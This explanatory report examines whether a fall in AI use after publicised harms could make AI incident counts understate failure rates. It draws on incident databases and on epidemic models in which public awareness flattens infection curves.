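# Can public reaction to AI harms make incident counts understate how often AI systems fail?

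## Why a count of incidents is not a failure rate

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or comes close to it, such as when a driverless car hits a cyclist or a chatbot encourages a suicidal user. Volunteers, researchers and regulators keep lists of these events. The lists provide much of the public evidence for post-deployment monitoring, which tracks how AI systems behave and what harm they do after release. The incident count is the number of harms that a database, regulator or company records in a given period. People may naturally read a change in this count as a change in how dangerous AI is.

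Treating a count of incidents as a failure rate can mislead when a harm makes the news. Some people who hear about it will use the system less or stop using it (an awareness response). With less use, there are fewer harms to record, even if each use is as risky as before. Epidemiologists have seen this effect in outbreaks where frightened people cut their contacts and the case curve flattened. The question here is whether public reaction to AI harms similarly makes the count understate how often the systems fail.

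As a matter of arithmetic, public reaction to AI harms can make incident counts understate how often AI systems fail. Suppose an AI system is used ten million times a month and does harm once in every 100,000 uses, and one harm in five is recorded in a database. Newspapers then publicise one of the harms, and use drops by 40%. In the same month, a botched update makes each use 25% more likely to do harm. If one harm in five is still recorded, the monthly count falls from 20 to 15 even though the failure rate has risen.

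| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the month | 10,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Harms per 100,000 uses | 1 | 1.25 |
| Harms that occur | 100 | 75 |
| Share of harms that reach the database | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded harms | 20 | 15 |

Anyone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that the system improved by a quarter, even though it got worse that month. This is an example of masking, which in this report means a fall in use that makes the failure rate, judged by the count, look lower or slower-growing than it is.

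### Three factors in every count

The example works because an incident count is the product of three numbers:

**count = exposure × failure rate × reported share**

Changes in exposure, failure rate and reported share also multiply. In the example, exposure fell to 0.6 of its old value, the failure rate rose to 1.25 times its old value and the reported share did not change, so the count fell to 0.6 × 1.25 × 1 = 0.75 of its old value. With exposure down by 40%, the failure rate could have risen by almost 67% before the count returned to 20.

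*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, which leaves the analyst to choose a unit of use, such as miles driven, conversations or prescriptions. For health care, *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists three candidates: every output a model produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient visit during which an AI system is running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician sees. If doctors read about a bad AI diagnosis and begin to ignore the software's advice, the numbers of outputs and visits stay the same, and only the count of AI-assisted decisions falls. An analyst who counted outputs or visits would therefore miss the doctors' reaction.

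The failure rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. It is an average over everyone who uses the system and everything they use it for, so it can move without any change in the software. If cautious people with low-risk uses are the ones who leave, the average among those who stay goes up. (If the people most at risk leave, it goes down. Either way this is selective withdrawal.)

The reported share is the fraction of harms that end up in the count. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel. Someone has to notice the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it has to exist, survive and reach someone who will report it. The database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Losses at these six steps compound. If each step let through 80% of harms, about 26% would reach the count; at 60% per step, fewer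 than 5% would. Sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English-speaking victims pass through fairly easily. The harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little press coverage probably never appears in the count.

Publicity can get more harms through several of those steps at once, because victims learn to recognise what happened to them and reporters look for more cases. This effect, called stimulated reporting, works against masking. If the reported share in the example had gone from 20% to 30%, the database would have recorded 22 or 23 harms, and the count would have risen even though use fell. Whether publicity raises or lowers a count therefore depends on the sizes of these changes, which have to be measured because the identity does not determine them.

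### How much harm, and how dangerous each use is

Two questions are easy to run together here. One is how much harm is occurring. The other is how dangerous each use is.

When people stay away from a system, the total harm it causes falls. In the example, 25 fewer people came to harm. A hospital planning beds or a fund paying compensation needs this total. The drop would have been larger without the update, because six million uses at the old failure rate would have produced 60 harms, 15 fewer than actually occurred. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full analysis has to look at net harm, which includes harm from whatever people do instead. Someone who gives up driverless taxis and drives home tired still faces risk.

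The risk of each use may not fall when people stop using a system. That risk is the number that matters to a person deciding whether to use the system, or to a regulator deciding whether to let a company expand. It also affects how many harms occur if people return. If all the lapsed users in the example came back, the system would cause 125 harms a month, a quarter more than before anybody heard of the problem, and an agency that had relaxed because the count was down would be poorly prepared.

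Mengesha and colleagues use this distinction to classify AI harms by two separate trends, exposure and harm per unit of exposure. They call a harm "escalating" when both are rising, and "mitigating" when exposure rises but harm per unit of exposure falls. The case in the example, where fewer people are exposed but outcomes are worse for those who remain, is "concentrating", and for it they recommend targeted protection and an investigation into why the harm is getting worse. A raw count cannot distinguish that case from "receding", where neither trend is getting worse and the recommended response may be to do nothing further.

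### What the public databases collect

Most statements about the number of AI incidents in the world go back to two sources, and both rest mainly on news.

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is meant to index harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone may submit a report, but 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted. Most contributors pass on an article they have read about an incident. Human editors then check the submission and merge reports about the same event into one entry. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found between one and 58 reports per incident. The standard for harm is a plausible argument that it occurred, so the entries are allegations, not findings.

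The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is almost entirely automated. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. The pipeline adds new articles to an event for four days. A later article, such as one about a lawsuit, is likely to appear as a separate event, so the monitor can count one harm more than once. OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries since, which makes counts from before and after that date harder to compare.

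Both totals have climbed steeply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the AI Incident Database fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Growth continued into 2026. Atherton (2026) reported 108 new entries in *AI Incident Roundup* for the three months to the end of January, and later reported 148 for May to July. Some of these entries describe older events. The OECD monitor covers more, and its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI. Its combined total of incidents and hazards was about 18,935 when its newest entry was dated 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 when its newest entry was dated 5 December, an increase of nearly 30 a day.

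Closer media scrutiny accounts for part of the rise in recorded incidents, Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026) in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. He added that journalists cover only some incidents and contributors submit only some of the coverage. The database took in fewer reports in 2022, but Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute the drop to limits in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents, so it should not be read as an improvement in safety.

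The effect of public reaction on an incident count also depends on which kinds of incident are counted. Booth reports that since 2023 incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those from driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. A deepfake scam does not depend on the victim choosing to use an AI system, and news about scams is unlikely to deter scammers. If the public used AI products less, the count would therefore change little for a good part of what these databases now hold. It is more plausible that public reaction masks failures where the person at risk also decides whether to use the system.

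### The missing denominator

Turning a count into a failure rate requires dividing it by exposure, which nobody outside the company knows for most AI systems. Santoro calls this the denominator problem. If reports of harm double in a year, systems may be failing twice as often, people may be using them twice as much, or detection or reporting may have improved. The count is the same in each case. Driverless cars are the exception, because companies and regulators record miles. Deepfakes have no agreed unit of exposure. Nearly every very large American company uses software to track job applicants, but employers need not disclose when AI shapes a hiring decision, so the number of such decisions is unknown.

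Falling counts are just as hard to interpret. Booth notes that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while other categories grew. These harms may have become less common, or editors may have tired of covering them. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, does find that some themes are getting less coverage relative to others. According to the OECD site, incidents have also declined as a share of all AI news, but that share is not a failure rate because it is measured against news stories about AI rather than uses of AI.

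*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the same three factors as confounders of any uncorrected count, as do Mengesha and colleagues. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It states that its counts do not estimate how common failures are, because they reflect who publishes. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site.

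However, warnings against reading incident counts as failure rates are nearly always about growing use. Abraham and colleagues worry that incident reports will lead people to think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. Mengesha and colleagues give an example from driverless cars. US regulators recorded 537 qualifying incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but estimated miles driven rose from about 57 million to about 187 million, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

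*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attempts the same correction for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its incident index, which combines database entries, lawsuits, and moderation and account-ban figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, grew by roughly 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while its usage index grew by roughly 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to usage fell by more than 80%, which the paper takes as a sign that the systems are becoming more reliable per unit of use.

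That conclusion needs care because dividing a count by exposure gives the failure rate multiplied by the reported share. An 80% drop could in principle happen with no change in the failure rate, if the reported share fell to a fifth of its old level. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing as AI failures become routine. They also note that the company figures include harms that moderators prevented, which is a bias in the other direction. A fivefold fall in reporting within two years, across news, lawsuits and company disclosures, would be surprising, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the index can't show how much.

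By the same identity, a fall in exposure can lower the incident count even if the failure rate hasn't dropped. This masking has had far less attention than the effect of rising exposure, partly because AI use as a whole is not shrinking. The usage index of Trout and colleagues rose about nineteenfold in two years. Masking is therefore more likely to be visible in a single product or group of users, perhaps only in the weeks after a scandal, than in worldwide annual totals.

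Comparing trends instead of levels does not solve this problem. Mengesha and colleagues argue, correctly, that comparing two periods with the same method cancels out a stable bias, so an unknown reported share does not distort the comparison if it stays constant. But publicity can change both exposure and the reported share in the same week. Mengesha and colleagues also concede that their method cannot detect a spike that reverses within a period. If a product lost 40% of its use at the start of March and regained it all at the end of May, its exposure for the year would be only about 10% lower, and a failure rate that worsened during those three months would barely show in the annual figures.

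## How awareness flattens an epidemic curve

Epidemiologists usually model an outbreak by sorting the population into groups and specifying how fast people move between them. In the standard version, called SEIR after the initials of its four groups, everyone starts out susceptible. People who catch the virus are first "exposed", meaning they carry it but can't yet pass it on. They then become infectious, and finally "removed" when they recover with immunity or die. SEIR adds the exposed group to a model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. Almost all later disease models build on that 1927 model, according to *Modelling the influence of human behaviour on the spread of infectious diseases* (Funk, Salathé and Jansen, 2010).

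The number of new infections per day is β × S × I, where I is the number of infectious people, S is the share of the population still susceptible, and β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. If people stay infectious for 1/γ days on average, one case infects β/γ others at the start, before anyone is immune or careful. That ratio is the basic reproduction number, R0. *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) sets β at 0.5 and the infectious period at six days, so R0 is 3. It models a population of ten million and assumes the virus kills 1% of those it infects.

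If nobody changes their behaviour, the model's curve has a single peak. Each case leads to three more at first, but as people recover, more and more contacts are with someone immune. Infections peak when only a third of the population is still susceptible, because each case then infects just one other person on average. This is the herd immunity threshold. With the values above, deaths peak at roughly 3,700 a day, and the virus eventually infects about 94% of the population.

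In the first wave of COVID-19, deaths in many American states fell much more slowly than they had risen, and in some they hardly fell at all. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose early forecasts influenced American policy in 2020, had assumed that the curve of deaths would be symmetric, so that a state two weeks before its peak would be back at the same level four weeks later. Most people in these states were still susceptible, so herd immunity could not explain why deaths had stopped rising.

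### Deriving the plateau

Weitz and colleagues changed one term of the SEIR model. They let people react to the number of deaths per day, δ, by dividing transmission by a quantity that grows with it:

**new infections per day = βSI / (1 + (δ/δc)^k)**

The constant δc is the level of daily deaths at which people react. When daily deaths equal δc, the divisor is 2, so transmission is half its normal value. The exponent k sets how sharply people react near δc. If δc is 50 deaths a day, then at 25 deaths a day transmission is still 94% of normal for k = 4, but only 67% for k = 1. At 100 deaths a day, transmission is 6% of normal for k = 4 and 33% for k = 1. A high k therefore describes people who mostly ignore the virus until daily deaths approach δc and then stay home.

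Infections stop growing when new infections equal the number of people who cease to be infectious, which is γI per day:

**βSI / (1 + (δ/δc)^k) = γI**

The number of infectious people cancels. Dividing by γ and writing R0 for β/γ leaves R0 × S = 1 + (δ/δc)^k. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so S is close to 1, and solving for δ gives the level at which deaths settle:

**δ ≈ δc (R0 − 1)^(1/k)**

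If R0 is 3 and the reaction level is 50 deaths a day, the plateau is 100 deaths a day for k = 1, about 71 for k = 2 and about 59 for k = 4. The same formula gives the plateau for viruses with other values of R0.

| Deaths per day at the plateau (δc = 50) | R0 = 2 | R0 = 3 | R0 = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| k = 2 | 50 | 71 | 100 |
| k = 4 | 50 | 59 | 71 |

In the middle row, raising R0 from 2 to 5 only doubles the plateau, from 50 deaths a day to 100. Doubling the reaction level has the same effect. With a sharper response, R0 matters even less, and the plateau approaches δc. The height of the curve therefore depends heavily on how many deaths people tolerate, and an observer may learn little about the virus from it.

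The plateau holds because people react to changes in deaths. If deaths rise above it, people cut their contacts further, each case infects fewer than one other person, and deaths come back down. If deaths drop below it, people relax and infections grow again. Each case therefore infects about one other person during the plateau, whether R0 is 2 or 5, so the behavioural response masks how transmissible the disease is. This masking also affects statistical estimates. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) found that models without a behavioural response underestimate R0.

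A plateau can also last a long time. At 71 deaths a day, the virus infects about 7,100 people a day, so it would take about 140 days to infect a tenth of the ten million. Even then, with S = 0.9, the formula gives a plateau of about 65 deaths a day. The population remains far from herd immunity throughout, and if people went back to their old habits, infections would grow almost as fast as at the beginning.

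Other modellers have reached similar results in different ways. In *Epidemic Plateau* (2020), people tighten their precautions when the daily number of recoveries crosses a threshold, and the number of infected people levels off when daily recoveries equal that threshold. With a threshold of 40 recoveries a day and 12% of infected people recovering daily, that happens at about 333 infected people. *Homeostatic behavioural response to COVID-19 infections returns R to a set-point* (2022) concluded from countries' reported cases that behaviour kept the number of people each case infected near 1. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because any epidemic that goes a long time without dying out or infecting everyone must average about 1 over that period, whatever the reason. Also, just under a quarter of the daily case numbers were zero, often because a country hadn't reported that day.

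A curve can also flatten without any change in behaviour, because local outbreaks that peak at different times can add up to a flat total. *Why can we observe a plateau* (2020) modelled a population as several groups, with the virus spreading from one to another, and produced a national plateau like the one Brazil reached about four months after its first case. The parameters were not realistic values for Brazil, so the result shows only that geographic spread could have produced the plateau there. A flat curve alone is therefore not evidence of an awareness response. Telling the two explanations apart requires data on behaviour or on individual places.

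### How late news produces waves

People who die of COVID-19 have often spent weeks in hospital first, so today's deaths reflect infections from some time ago. In the model so far, deaths follow quickly on infection, so Weitz and colleagues added a hospital stage before death that lasts 7 to 28 days on average. The plateau formula stays the same, because in a steady state 1% of infections still end in death however long the delay. But infections now overshoot the plateau and swing around it instead of settling smoothly, and the swings get larger as the hospital stay gets longer.

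The early growth rate explains the overshoot. With R0 at 3 and the other values above, infections double about every three and a half days before people react, so they can grow about fifteenfold in two weeks. By the time deaths are high enough to frighten people, far more infections have happened than the plateau allows, and the deaths from those infections are still to come. People then stay cautious for weeks after infections start to fall, because deaths remain high. Once deaths drop, people go out again, and the next wave builds before anyone notices. Someone watching infections fall could easily mistake the decline for the end of the epidemic.

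The delay in people's response determines whether the waves die out or continue indefinitely. Andò, De Reggi and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-induced oscillations in epidemic outbreaks with distributed memory*, studied a related model in which people respond to past infections and the supply of susceptible people never runs down. In that model, sustained waves are impossible if people respond instantly, but they can occur if people respond after a long enough fixed delay, even without seasonal changes, new births or fading immunity.

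Whether the plateau is stable depends on how people weight newer and older information, as well as on the average delay. If the newest information has the most influence and that influence fades exponentially, the plateau is stable for any average delay. If information instead has little influence at first, perhaps because diagnosis and reporting take time, and gains influence before fading, a long average delay can destabilise the plateau. Neither the delay nor the weighting changes where the plateau lies, in agreement with Weitz and colleagues.

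Waves can also occur without delay. Just, Saldaña and Xin (2016), in *Oscillations in epidemic models with spread of awareness*, left delay out of their model and let awareness pass from person to person and fade over time. The model cannot produce sustained waves with a single class of aware people, but it can with two, one of which takes weaker precautions and no longer warns others. Juher, Rojas and Saldaña (2020), in *Robustness of behaviourally-induced oscillations in epidemic models*, simulated the two-class version on random networks, with chance events and a low rate of imported cases, and the waves persisted.

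### Long memories turn the plateau into a decline

People may also respond to the total number of deaths, which Weitz and colleagues call long-term awareness. They added a second term to the divisor, which becomes 1 + (δ/δc)^k + (D/Dc)^k, where D is cumulative deaths and Dc is the total at which long-term awareness alone halves transmission. Because cumulative deaths can't fall, this part of the response never weakens, even when daily deaths decline.

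Setting new infections equal to removals as before, with almost everyone susceptible, gives (δ/δc)^k + (D/Dc)^k ≈ R0 − 1. Both kinds of awareness reduce transmission, and the second accounts for more of the reduction as deaths accumulate. One example uses k = 2, R0 = 3, a reaction level of 50 deaths a day and a Dc of 5,000 deaths, one of the values that Weitz and colleagues tried. If we ignore the hospital delay, the balance starts at 71 deaths a day, falls to about 50 by the time 5,000 people have died, and reaches zero at roughly 7,000 deaths. From then on, memory of past deaths is enough by itself to make the outbreak shrink.

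By that time the virus has infected only about 7% of the population, so more than nine people in ten can still catch it, and R0 is still 3. Even so, the curve has risen and fallen much as it would in the standard model. The decline lasts only as long as the memory does. Weitz and colleagues expect real behaviour to combine short and long memories, with the long one fading somewhat.

### The test on 17 American states

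To see whether people had behaved this way, Weitz and colleagues compared movement with daily deaths up to 7 June 2020 in the 17 states where smoothed deaths had peaked above ten a day. They combined Google's reports of how often people went to shops, workplaces, stations and other places into a single mobility index, which stands in for the behaviour that people change when they are afraid.

In the simple model, mobility should fall while deaths rise and reach its lowest point when deaths peak. It should then recover as deaths fall or, if people have long memories, stay low. But in most of the states, mobility began to rise before deaths peaked. The two exceptions were Washington, which followed the model's prediction, and New York, where mobility fell and recovered roughly in step with deaths.

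Weitz and colleagues responded by adding fatigue to the model. Current deaths still reduce mobility, but the effect weakens as cumulative deaths rise, until mobility returns to normal. This produces the early rebound. But if infections depend only on mobility, deaths rise along with it until herd immunity stops them, which had not happened in the states. The model matched the general pattern only when accumulating deaths also led to a lasting drop in the chance of infection per contact, for example because people wore masks or met outdoors. Deaths then peak once, shortly after mobility reaches its low point, as they did in nearly all the states.

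The data went against the simple awareness model's predictions of how much people would move around. They are compatible with a wider version in which people tire of staying at home but keep other precautions. Weitz and colleagues built that version after seeing the data and describe it as a proof of concept. If they are right, the lasting change must be in mask-wearing or the distance people kept from each other, but they had no measurements of either. State governments were also imposing and lifting restrictions in those months, and the mobility figures don't distinguish people who were tired of staying home from people who were newly allowed to go out.

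Direct evidence on fatigue is mixed. *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* followed 50,000 British adults for the first 11 months of the pandemic. Their average self-reported compliance fell only slightly between the first lockdown and the autumn of 2020 and recovered in the winter wave, although a minority became much less careful and never fully recovered. *The fading impact of lockdowns* also notes a lack of earlier evidence that fatigue caused mobility to rise. By contrast, *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions* found falling adherence in two separate sets of Italian movement data, but could only speculate about the reasons. Most people may have become more selective about which precautions they kept. An average would also hide a careless minority large enough to affect transmission.

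In a broader comparison, *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) fitted three models to the first wave of deaths in nine places, from London and New York to Jakarta and Bogotá. In the first model, transmission followed Google's mobility data. In the second, frightened people moved into a separate, more careful group and gradually returned. The third divided transmission by 1 plus a multiple of recent deaths plus a multiple of cumulative deaths, which is nearly the Weitz formula with both kinds of awareness and k = 1.

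All three models could reproduce the general shape of the curves. For forecasts up to four weeks ahead, Gozzi and colleagues scored each model against a naive forecast that deaths would stay where they were. A score of 1 means no better than the naive forecast, and lower scores mean smaller errors. The model with a careful group had a median score of 0.64, the mobility model 0.67 and the formula 0.83. The formula did better than the careful-group model on the timing and height of the peak, and no model was best on every measure. A model with no behavioural data could match or beat one that tracked people's actual movements, which supports the general idea that deaths drive caution. It gives less support to the particular equation that yields the plateau formula. As in the test on the 17 states, these models don't separate voluntary caution from government orders.

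### From Capasso and Serio to models of fatigue

In 1978 Capasso and Serio proposed a version of the three-group model in which infections don't rise in proportion to the number of infectious people. They reasoned, in a passage quoted in Funk, Salathé and Jansen's review, that people may cut down on contacts when very many others are ill. Later modellers called this a "psychological" effect. *Psychological effect can lead to bistability in epidemics* (2020) describes its strong form, in which the pressure of infection falls once enough people are infected. In the Weitz formula, which belongs to the same family, the risk to a susceptible person levels off as the number of infectious people grows if k = 1, and rises and then falls if k = 2 or 4.

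Early models largely left out how people learn of an outbreak and how long they stay careful. In 2008, Epstein and colleagues modelled fear spreading alongside the disease and found that people who hide and later re-emerge can set off several waves. *The spread of awareness and its impact on epidemic outbreaks* (Funk, Gilad and colleagues, 2009) modelled awareness spreading by word of mouth. If everyone mixes with everyone, awareness makes an outbreak smaller but does not change how contagious a virus has to be to start one. If news stays close to the cases, so that the people most at risk are the best informed, awareness can stop an outbreak altogether, provided the virus is not too contagious. The effect is strongest when people hear the news from the same people who might infect them.

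Funk and colleagues acknowledged in their 2010 review that almost nobody had checked such models against observations. Data on deaths and movement during the COVID-19 pandemic later made tests like those of Weitz and Gozzi possible. Since then, theorists have paid more attention to how caution breaks down.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent dilemma and periodic oscillation in the nonlinear interplay*, argue that more danger does not always bring more caution. In their model, people weigh the inconvenience of a precaution against how much it lowers their risk. For example, a precaution might halve the rate at which someone would catch the virus and cause 1 unit of inconvenience, while an infection causes 6 units of harm. If the chance of infection is 75% without the precaution and 50% with it, the benefit is a quarter of 6, or 1.5 units, and the precaution is worth taking. When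 the virus is everywhere, the chances might be 99% and 92%. The benefit is then less than half a unit, and people give up because they expect to be infected anyway. As the virus becomes more contagious, precautions in the model first spread and then collapse, and infections jump. Publicity that exaggerates the danger can bring on the collapse sooner. If people behave like this, an awareness response could hold a curve flat up to a point and then fail suddenly, whereas in the Weitz model people only become more careful as deaths rise. The argument is theoretical, and it depends on the precaution being imperfect.

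*Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (Mohammed and Alsammani, 2026) includes fatigue in its model. Infections raise awareness at one rate, and fatigue reduces it at another. Aware people withdraw from all contact for a while, so they take time to return even when worry fades. R0 in this model does not depend on behaviour. The long-run level of infection does, but the awareness and fatigue rates affect it only through their ratio, so a population that reacts twice as strongly and tires twice as fast ends up with the same amount of disease. As fatigue approaches zero, so does the level of infection. For some parameter values, the time people take to return is enough to produce repeating waves, even if news of infections spreads without delay. Mohammed and Alsammani had no direct estimates of how quickly people withdraw or return, and they replenished the susceptible population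 much faster than human births would, so the timing of their waves is not a forecast.

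## Two outbreaks in which behaviour hid how contagious a virus was

If caution flattens an epidemic curve, an analyst who ignores that caution should underestimate how contagious the virus is. Researchers have tested this by fitting two models to the same outbreak data, one that lets behaviour change and one that doesn't, and comparing the estimates. They did this for the 2009 flu outbreak in central Mexico, where they had a daily measure of behaviour, and for the first wave of COVID-19 in 20 American locations, where they had to infer behaviour from deaths.

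### Television viewing in Mexico City

Mexico confirmed its first cases of a new flu virus, A/H1N1, on 23 April 2009. The next day the government closed schools in and around Mexico City. It also closed restaurants and cinemas and cancelled large gatherings. Schools reopened on 11 May. In *Accounting for behavioral responses during a flu epidemic using home television viewing*, Springborn, Chowell and colleagues (2015) estimated how much people changed their behaviour in between.

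Nobody had recorded people's contacts, so the researchers estimated them from television ratings. A research firm electronically recorded how much television a representative panel of the city's residents watched at home. The normal amount was 1.7 hours a day per person. The researchers assumed that people watch more television when they spend more time at home, and that they meet others in proportion to the time they spend out.

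During the closures, viewing was 13.6% above normal on average. It rose by about 20% in the first week, then fell almost to normal before the closures ended. Children's viewing rose by 23.7% and adults' by 8.9%, as expected with schools shut. After the closures, viewing dropped below normal for several days, perhaps because people were making up for missed outings.

Springborn and colleagues then fitted three SEIR models to laboratory-confirmed cases from 1 April to 11 May. Each model splits the transmission rate into C, the average number of contacts a person has per day, and the chance that a contact passes on the virus. Contacts correspond to exposure in an incident count, and the chance per contact corresponds to the failure rate. In the standard model, transmission is constant. In the second, it can drop by a fixed amount while the closures last. In the third, it can vary daily with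 Δ, the proportional change in television viewing.

| Model | Transmission rate | ρ0 | ρ1 | Average transmission during closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ρ0 × C | 0.0565 | none | 100% of normal |
| Fixed shift | (ρ0 + ρ1) × C during closures, ρ0 × C otherwise | 0.0642 | −0.0233 | 64% of normal |
| Television | (ρ0 + ρ1 × Δ) × C | 0.0647 | −0.1516 | 68% of normal |

Here ρ0 is the chance of transmission per contact in normal conditions, and ρ1 measures the response. The television model estimates the relationship between viewing and transmission from the cases, rather than assuming that 20% more viewing means 20% fewer contacts. The estimate implies that a 20% rise in viewing went with a 47% fall in transmission. The value of C comes from European surveys, so the differences between the models matter more than the absolute numbers.

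Ignoring behaviour lowered the estimate of ρ0 by 12% relative to the fixed-shift model and 13% relative to the television model. Differences of this size matter because infections compound. When Springborn and colleagues removed the behavioural response from either model, the projected total of confirmed cases by 11 May more than quadrupled.

They also refitted the models to the first 15 days of data, then to the first 16, and so on up to 41. The models roughly agreed until 24 April. After that, the two behavioural estimates of ρ0 stayed near 0.064, while the standard estimate fell every day because the standard model could only account for the slower growth during closures by lowering ρ0. A health official who refitted the standard model every morning would have thought that the virus was becoming less contagious.

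The same model also predicted too many new cases over the following four days. Its single transmission rate was a compromise between the weeks before the closures and the closures themselves. That made it too high for the closures and too low to show how contagious the virus was. The behavioural models forecast better, although the television model had the advantage of viewing figures for the days it was predicting. By the end of the closures all three models predicted too many cases, which suggests that something they left out, such as masks or hand-washing, was also slowing the virus.

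The weak point of the study is the television data. The fixed-shift model fitted the cases significantly better than the television model did. Cases levelled off when viewing jumped, as expected, but when viewing faded in early May, cases soon began to fall instead of picking up again. Neither model was clearly better with 38 days of data or fewer, so the fixed-shift model's advantage depends on the last few days. People may have stayed at home but tired of television, or they may have gone out and taken more care. The study is good evidence that transmission dropped during the closures and that ignoring the drop biases the estimate, but weaker evidence that television viewing tracks the drop. It also can't show whether people changed their behaviour out of fear or to comply with the closures.

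*Characterizing the Epidemiology of the 2009 Influenza A/H1N1 Pandemic in Mexico* (Chowell, Echevarría-Zuno and colleagues, 2011), an earlier analysis of the same outbreak, found a drop of similar size. It estimated that the number of people each case infected fell from 2.2 to 1.0 when the closures began. Using a transmission model, the researchers estimated the reduction at about 30% from confirmed cases and 36% from everyone with flu-like symptoms. Both studies used the same surveillance system and shared an author, so they don't independently confirm each other. Chowell and colleagues also note that testing expanded quickly in the first weeks, which could have exaggerated early growth, and that the 1.2 million doses of an antiviral drug Mexico used around the time schools closed may have contributed to the drop.

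They also found that each case had infected only 1.3 others during a two-week school holiday earlier in April. Springborn and colleagues treated all of 1 to 23 April, including the holiday, as normal, so even their higher estimates of ρ0 may be too low for an ordinary school term.

### Why early growth is a poor guide to final size

In Mexico the standard model's forecasts went wrong within four days. Over a whole outbreak the error can be far larger. In a standard model, the final size A, which is the share of the population that eventually catches the virus, depends only on R0:

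**−ln(1 − A) = R0 × A**

If analysts know how long people stay infectious, they can work out R0 from early growth and use this equation to predict the outbreak's final size. With an R0 of 2, about 80% of people eventually catch the virus.

*Systematic biases in disease forecasting* (Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz, 2019) compares the standard model with one in which people cut their contacts as current or cumulative cases rise. Outbreaks in the two models begin at almost the same speed, because at first there are too few cases for people to react to. But the outbreak in which people react ends with far fewer cases.

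Suppose, for example, that people respond to the share of the population that has ever caught the virus, c, and never relax. Their response divides transmission by 1 + c/0.1, so transmission is half its normal value once 10% have caught it. The standard final size equation still holds, with (1 + 0.1 × R0)/1.1 in place of R0. A virus with an R0 of 2 then infects about 16% of people, compared with 80% if nobody reacts. One with an R0 of 4 infects about 40%, which is half as many as the less contagious virus infects when nobody reacts. An analyst who put that 40% into the standard equation would conclude that R0 was about 1.3.

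Early growth can therefore give a reasonable estimate of R0 even when it predicts the outbreak's final size poorly. But early data are sparse, which makes R0 difficult to estimate in practice. The estimate of 2.2 for Mexico just before the closures had a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.1.

Eksin and colleagues tested whether frequent updates could correct a bad forecast, using a Kalman filter, a method that adjusts a model's estimates after each new observation. When the outbreak included behaviour change, the behavioural model corrected its early errors, but the standard model still performed poorly after repeated updates because it had no way to represent that change.

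### Deaths from COVID-19 in 20 American locations

Pant and colleagues looked for these errors in deaths from 1 March to 1 July 2020 in 19 states and the District of Columbia. They fitted a model with constant transmission and three in which transmission falls as daily deaths rise. These three behavioural models multiply normal transmission by a factor that depends on M, the number of daily deaths, and ζ, the population's sensitivity to those deaths. The table gives the transmission that remains when ζ is 0.05, the highest value they allowed.

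| Form of the response | Factor | 10 deaths a day | 50 deaths a day | 100 deaths a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1/(1 + ζM) | 67% | 29% | 17% |
| Exponential | e^(−ζM) | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Mixed | e^(−ζM)/(1 + ζM) | 40% | 2% | 0.1% |

The rational form is the formula of Weitz and colleagues with k = 1. All three forms depend only on current deaths, so they leave out fatigue and memory of earlier deaths. If ζ is zero, each becomes the constant model.

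For each location and model, a computer drew possible values for R0, the number of people infected at the start, the death rate and, in the behavioural models, ζ. It simulated daily deaths for each set of values and kept the sets that came close to the real daily deaths. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, requiring a closer match each time and keeping 1,000 sets per round. The sets kept in the last round give a range of plausible values for R0 and the final size.

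The constant model gave a lower R0 than the mixed model in all 20 locations. The median gap was 1.26, with a range from 0.15 to 2.67. For example, an R0 of 2 instead of 3.26 means each early case infects about 40% fewer people. Yet the constant model projected a larger final epidemic in all 20 locations, by a median of 2.96 percentage points and as much as 7.87 points in Wisconsin. The other two behavioural models produced the same pattern.

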